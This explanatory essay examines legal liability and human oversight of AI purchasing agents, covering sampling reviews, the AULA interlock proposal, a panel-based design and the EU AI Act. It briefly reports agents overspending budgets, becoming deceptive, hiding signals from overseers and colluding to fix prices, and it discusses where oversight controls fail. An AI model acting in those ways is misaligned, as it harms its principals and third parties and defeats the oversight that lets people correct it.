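Reviewers can estimate how often agents make mistakes by checking a random sample of deals. If 1% of all deals are bad, reviewers who check 1,000 should find about ten bad ones, and their estimate of the error rate will usually fall between 0.4% and 1.6%. At six minutes per deal, this takes 100 hours. A sample of that size is almost as accurate for a billion deals as for ten million, so sampling is one of the few forms of human review whose workload doesn't grow with the number of agents.

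Sampling won't stop a particular bad deal, and it underestimates the error rate if reviewers miss errors. If a sample of 1,000 deals contains 10 bad ones and reviewers catch 20% of them, they will find about two and conclude that the error rate is 0.2% instead of 1%. The marketplace can correct for this by adding some deals it knows are bad and counting how many the reviewers reject. If they reject 20% of these test cases, it divides 0.2% by 0.2 and estimates the true rate at 1%.

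Anthropic's experiment, a planted test of this kind, shows that the method can expose weak review. It isn't evidence that planting cases makes people more careful, because the testers did not know what the study was measuring. If each of the 1,250 reviewers got one planted case a day, the marketplace would have 1,250 results daily, enough to see whether attention falls during a shift. If it does, the marketplace could reduce the workload.

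Reviewing a random sample of deals is unlikely to catch rare disasters. If one deal in 100,000 is ruinous, a sample of 1,000 has only about a 1% chance of including one. A marketplace would have to look for such deals deliberately, by sending reviewers the deals with the largest possible losses and those with the most unusual terms.

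## Who is bound by an agent's deal, and a proposed legal check on each act

When reviewers miss a bad deal, or nobody reviews it, someone still has to pay. Suppose Ruth tells her bicycle shop's agent to buy a set of wheels for at most $500, but it agrees with a wholesaler's agent to pay $700. Whether Ruth owes the $700 depends mostly on what the wholesaler knew, or should have known, about her limit.

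### A $500 limit and a $700 deal

Ruth can't get out of the deal just because no human approved it. Section 14 of the US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets two programs form a contract even if no person knew what the programs were doing or reviewed the terms. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14* is one state's version. Every state except New York has adopted the Act, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*.

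The Act treats a program as its user's tool, so Ruth is generally responsible for what hers does. The Act lets a person undo a mistake, such as ordering 1,000 items instead of 100, only if they made it while dealing with someone else's program and had no chance to correct it. If Ruth's own program makes the mistake, ordinary contract law applies, which would usually help her only if the wholesaler had reason to know that something was wrong.

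Agency law starts from Ruth's instructions instead. Her agent had no actual authority to spend more than $500, so she is bound only if it had apparent authority. If she had paid its earlier $700 orders without complaint, the wholesaler could reasonably assume that it was allowed to spend that much. A wholesaler who had never dealt with her would have a weaker case, because an agent can't create its own authority by claiming to have it. A court might still decide that Ruth vouched for the agent by giving it her shop's name and payment card. Judges developed these rules for human agents, and courts have not settled how closely the rules apply to software.

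The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL, 2025) has published a guide with its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries can adopt into their own law. The Model Law attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected, unless the parties have agreed on a different procedure. The order is therefore Ruth's and not her software's, but this doesn't settle what she owes, because the Model Law separates attribution from liability and doesn't change agency law.

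The Model Law's optional Article 8 could give Ruth a defence. The wholesaler could not rely on the order if Ruth could not reasonably have expected it and the wholesaler knew, or should have known, that she did not expect it. The wholesaler should have been suspicious of a $7,000 price for wheels that normally cost $700, but would have had no reason to question the normal price. Ruth may also find it harder to call an overspend unexpected as agents' failings become better known. In the consumer experiment with cars and electronics, for example, one model exceeded its budget in 11.8% of cases.

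| Source of law | Wholesaler had no reason to suspect a limit | Wholesaler had seen the $500 limit |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Act and contract law | Ruth is bound | Ruth can probably cancel |
| Agency law | Ruth is bound if her behavior suggested the agent could spend $700 | Ruth is not bound |
| Model Law with Article 8 | Ruth is bound | Ruth can escape the deal if she could not have expected the overspend |

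The three approaches mostly agree when the wholesaler knew about the limit. They differ most over a first-time seller who knew nothing about Ruth.

If Ruth is bound, she pays the wholesaler $700. She may lose less than the $200 overspend, because she gets the wheels and could perhaps resell them for $650. Whether she can recover any remaining loss from the company that supplied her agent depends mainly on her contract with it. In PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a New York enforcement attorney argues that AI providers should bear such losses. A good reason for this is that a provider can fix a fault for all its customers at once, but current law has no general rule requiring it.

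If Ruth isn't bound, the wholesaler takes the wheels back and bears the cost of the failed sale. She should return them promptly, because keeping and using them could ratify the deal.

The safest course is for Ruth and the wholesaler to agree in advance that any order above $500 needs her signature. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting standard terms for automated deals between businesses, titled *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*. The European Law Institute had not yet approved their May draft.

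### What the EU's AI Act requires

Contract law lets Ruth do without sign-off. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight only for systems it classifies as high-risk, and an ordinary purchasing agent is not one of them.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. They must also be able to stay aware that people tend to trust machines too much.

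Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where two qualified people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Under *Recital 61* of the Act, AI that does legal analysis for arbitrators and other dispute resolution bodies can be high-risk only if the outcome of the proceedings has legal effects for the parties. A binding award would qualify, but a non-binding prediction might not. In its guidance on courts, the European Commission gives the example of a system that analyses the facts and submissions, identifies the relevant law and drafts a judgment. The American Arbitration Association's system does similar work for arbitrators, so a service like it in the EU would very likely be covered.

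These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment postponing them took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, including those used for dispute resolution. For AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

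### AULA: a check before each act

Article 14 leaves open how one person could oversee thousands of agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do this, called the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). Since nobody can intervene in deals that take milliseconds, the responsible person would decide in advance what an agent may do, by approving a legal document that also exists as code. A registry would link each agent to an identified person or company.

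A separate program, the legal interlock, then checks each act against the document before the act happens. Payment mandates work similarly for purchases, but AULA would also cover acts such as sharing data or creating another agent.

The interlock can allow an act, deny it or escalate it to the responsible person. It can also forward the act to a central system if the decision depends on information the interlock doesn't have, such as a total across many agents.

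Suppose Ruth's document allows purchases up to $500, requires her approval for those up to $1,000, and denies anything larger. The $700 order goes to Ruth with its exact terms and a record of the agent's authority. If she approves, the interlock carries out only that order. The agent can't suppress the request, or get approval for the wheels and then buy something else.

The wholesaler's own interlock also checks that the agent has valid authority, which would prevent most disputes like the one over the $700. This check would also help when Ruth withdraws an agent's authority. Under current law, a wholesaler who has dealt with the agent before and hasn't heard that she dismissed it may still be able to hold her to the agent's orders. With AULA, the cancellation would reach her trading partners' interlocks, which would block the agent and any sub-agents it had created. For sellers with no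 contract that provides for such notices, a new law would have to specify whether a registry entry counts as notice.

Ruth would want the wholesaler to learn that the agent may pay $700, but not that she might have approved $1,000. Blycha and colleagues intend to keep such internal limits private, but leave the details of private disclosure to a later specification.

### Rationing requests and adding approvers

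AULA also limits how often agents can ask for approval, because reviewers get tired. The responsible person's document sets the permitted rate. If an agent exceeds it, the interlock narrows what the agent may do or requires a second approver. Agents in a group share a combined limit, so an agent can't get more of a reviewer's time by copying itself. An agent also can't approve its copies' requests.

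Suppose Ruth has 100 agents that each act 50 times a day, and 2% of those acts need her approval. The number of requests per day is

100 × 50 × 0.02 = 100.

If she sets the limit at 40, the other 60 acts don't go ahead automatically. Her agents have to do less, or she has to find someone to help. The limit protects her attention but loses her some deals, and Blycha and colleagues do not estimate how many. A rival might also use up her limit by sending her agents strange offers. That would be annoying, but safer than letting a flood of requests wear her down until she approves a bad one.

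Some acts need several approvals. A large payment between two government agencies could require approval from both agencies' interlocks, and a military strike could require it from a commander's interlock and a legal officer's. Different organisations or officials run the interlocks, so one hacked system or careless person can't complete the act alone. As with AI panels, though, a second approver adds little protection if both make the same mistakes.

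The interlock records each approval under the name of the person who gave it. Blycha and colleagues expect a learning program to use these records to predict what that person would decide. The program could tighten an agent's limits by itself, within set bounds, but would need the person's approval to loosen them. If Ruth has approved every order between $500 and $800 for months, the program might propose that the interlock stop requiring her approval for orders in that range.

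That would be sensible if she had read the orders, but clicking "approve" without reading them leaves the same record, so the program could respond to her inattention by showing her even less. A marketplace could guard against this by testing reviewers with planted bad deals before it lets the program learn from their decisions.

### What AULA leaves unsolved

Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that AULA records a thoughtless approval but doesn't prevent it, since it isn't designed to ensure good judgment. They also leave open how to present requests clearly when agents would generate so many so quickly.

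The checks also depend on the quality of the documents behind them. Blycha and colleagues use legal scholar Noam Kolt's example of an agent that runs an online business profitably by dubious means. If the agent misled customers about prices, neither a spending limit nor a list of approved trading partners would stop it. AULA could use another AI model to check whether a message is misleading, but that model could be wrong.

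Another limit is that people can still run unregistered agents, and AULA's users can only refuse to deal with them. How much this would reduce harm depends on how many people and companies join.

AULA should suit large populations of agents in one respect, because a rule that Ruth approves once can cover any number of acts. Blycha and colleagues are running supercomputer simulations to compare AULA with ordinary controls, but they have not yet reported the results or how much delay the checks add. Their claims about what AULA would prevent are therefore based on its design rather than on evidence from a working market.

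### A panel instead of a signatory

In *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, Ruan (2026) starts from a different problem: the same agent often plans a task, carries it out and judges the result. Ruan argues that making each agent well behaved is not enough, and cites a simulated economy in which 31.4% of agents became deceptive during crises although nobody had rewarded deception.

Ruan's remedy is a "social contract" that divides the work among three branches, as in a government. One sets the rules for a task and another carries out the task. The third checks the result before anyone releases it or takes an irreversible step, and can escalate cases to a human review panel called the Judicial DAO. A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a group that usually decides by votes recorded on a blockchain.

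With AULA, the $700 order goes to Ruth, who would have to pay for it. In Ruan's design, it would go to an independent checker and, if necessary, to the panel. The panel might be more impartial in a dispute between Ruth and the wholesaler, but it wouldn't know whether she would pay $200 more for better wheels. A collective vote also makes it harder to hold any one person responsible.

Ruan illustrates the design with a financial settlement across several countries. The example shows how the parts should fit together, but it isn't evidence that panel members would judge well or could keep up with a large population of agents.

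### May a principal hand over the power to settle disputes?

Suppose Ruth buys the wheels and they arrive bent. She can let her agent accept a $100 refund, because the claim is hers to settle. She can also let it agree to arbitration, a bigger decision because she would give up most of her right to go to court. An arbitrator has less freedom to delegate. In *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*, the court held that the arbitrator could not hand his decision to anyone else.

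Human agents also need permission to pass on their authority, because the principal chose them for their judgment. Blycha and colleagues argue that the case for this rule may be even stronger for AI agents, because they can create sub-agents faster than anyone can review them. In AULA, the principal's document states whether an agent may delegate, and a sub-agent can never have more authority than the agent that created it. Ruth could therefore let her agents settle claims of up to $100 but require her approval before they accept an arbitration clause.

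Ruan's design relies on broader consent, since participants would accept the panel before knowing what their disputes would be. Ordinary arbitration clauses work much the same way, but a court might not recognise the panel's decision as an award. Ruan also acknowledges that more work is needed on when all participants would accept such decisions as legitimate. AULA handles this question better because it lets a principal delegate small settlements and keep control of everything else.

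### Who answers when a deal harms someone else?

Suppose Ruth's agent and a delivery company's agent agree on cheap deliveries at 4 a.m., and the diesel trucks make Lena's child's asthma worse. Both interlocks allow the deal because it breaks neither side's rules. The contract can settle how Ruth and the delivery company share the cost of a claim, but Lena never signed it, so it can't take away her right to sue.

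She would have to rely on ordinary law, such as negligence, and prove who caused the harm. AULA's records could help her by showing who authorised the deal. The public registry would not name that person, but the registrar could disclose the name where the law allowed it.

According to Blycha and colleagues, the most significant legal question AULA leaves open is how a contract that divides risk between two companies affects their liability to outsiders. It is also unsettled whether a company should have to pay for harm its agent causes even if the company was not at fault.

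In Ruan's design, the third branch could stop the deliveries before they harmed anyone. But someone would first have to write a rule that protects residents, and Lena has no obvious way to propose one. Ruan would also make agents put up a deposit, which they would lose if they broke the rules. That would punish the companies, but it would compensate Lena only if the money went to her under the rules.

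Neither design works well for harm that builds up over many deals. If 200 pairs of agents each make a deal that adds one truck to Lena's street, she may be unable to prove that any one deal made her child ill.

### What if buyers' agents agree to cap prices?

A purchasing agent told to find the lowest price could agree with other buyers' agents to pay suppliers no more than a set amount. PYMNTS's *When AI Agents Break the Rules, Who Pays?* (2026) raises this possibility and warns that the company using the agent could face antitrust scrutiny. The company and its AI vendor might then blame each other for not stopping the deal.

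Suppose the agents of ten bicycle shops agree to pay at most $400 for wheels that would otherwise cost $500. If each shop buys 100 sets a year, the wholesalers lose

10 × 100 × $100 = $100,000.

US antitrust law generally bars competing buyers, like competing sellers, from fixing prices together. Ruth couldn't excuse herself by saying that her software made the agreement. Under Article 10 of UNCITRAL's Model Law, using an automated system likewise doesn't by itself excuse anyone from following the law.

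Human sign-off on each purchase would do little here. Ruth would approve the wheels because $400 is under her $500 limit, and AULA's price checks would allow the purchases for the same reason. AULA's two-sided checks are also better at catching one party cheating the other than at catching two parties that both gain at a supplier's expense.

Ruth could forbid her agent to discuss prices with competitors' agents, and AULA could enforce that rule if it could read the messages. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that under their most private setting, AULA could not detect a pattern visible only in the messages' content. They also cite research in which AI agents hid signals from an overseer.

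Ruan's design may be better suited to this problem because it combines logs from many agents. A reviewer with those logs could notice that ten shops had all stopped bidding at $400, then punish any agreement between them and change the rules. But identical bids don't prove an agreement, because ten copies of the same model might each choose $400 if they have the same market data.

### Responsibility without control

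One reason to name a responsible person is that the law works partly by making people bear the consequences of their actions. An AI agent cannot pay damages itself, so the consequences have to fall on someone who can correct it or shut it down. Blycha and colleagues cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. If the airline had won, the customer would have had nobody to claim from. Naming the person who approves a deal also gives that person a reason to read it first.

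But a named person may have very little control. Suppose a marketplace hires Nadia to approve 400 deals in an eight-hour day. She has

480 / 400 = 1.2 minutes

for each, or 72 seconds. If she approves a ruinous deal, the record shows her name and the time. Yet her employer set that pace. This is Green's objection to oversight rules, and a system that records a name for every approval could make it easier to blame people like her.

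AULA partly addresses this because it also records the choice of how many requests reach a reviewer. An investigator could see that Nadia's employer had set her an impossible task, but the record would help her only if the investigator looked beyond her name.

It would be fairer to separate the duty to pay from personal blame. The marketplace should compensate people for the harm its agents cause, because it profits from them and can buy insurance or claim against its AI supplier. Nadia should be personally to blame only if she had enough time and information to spot the problem and could have refused without being punished. Ruth meets those conditions if she reads the order for $700 wheels and approves it, but Nadia, with 72 seconds per deal, usually would not.
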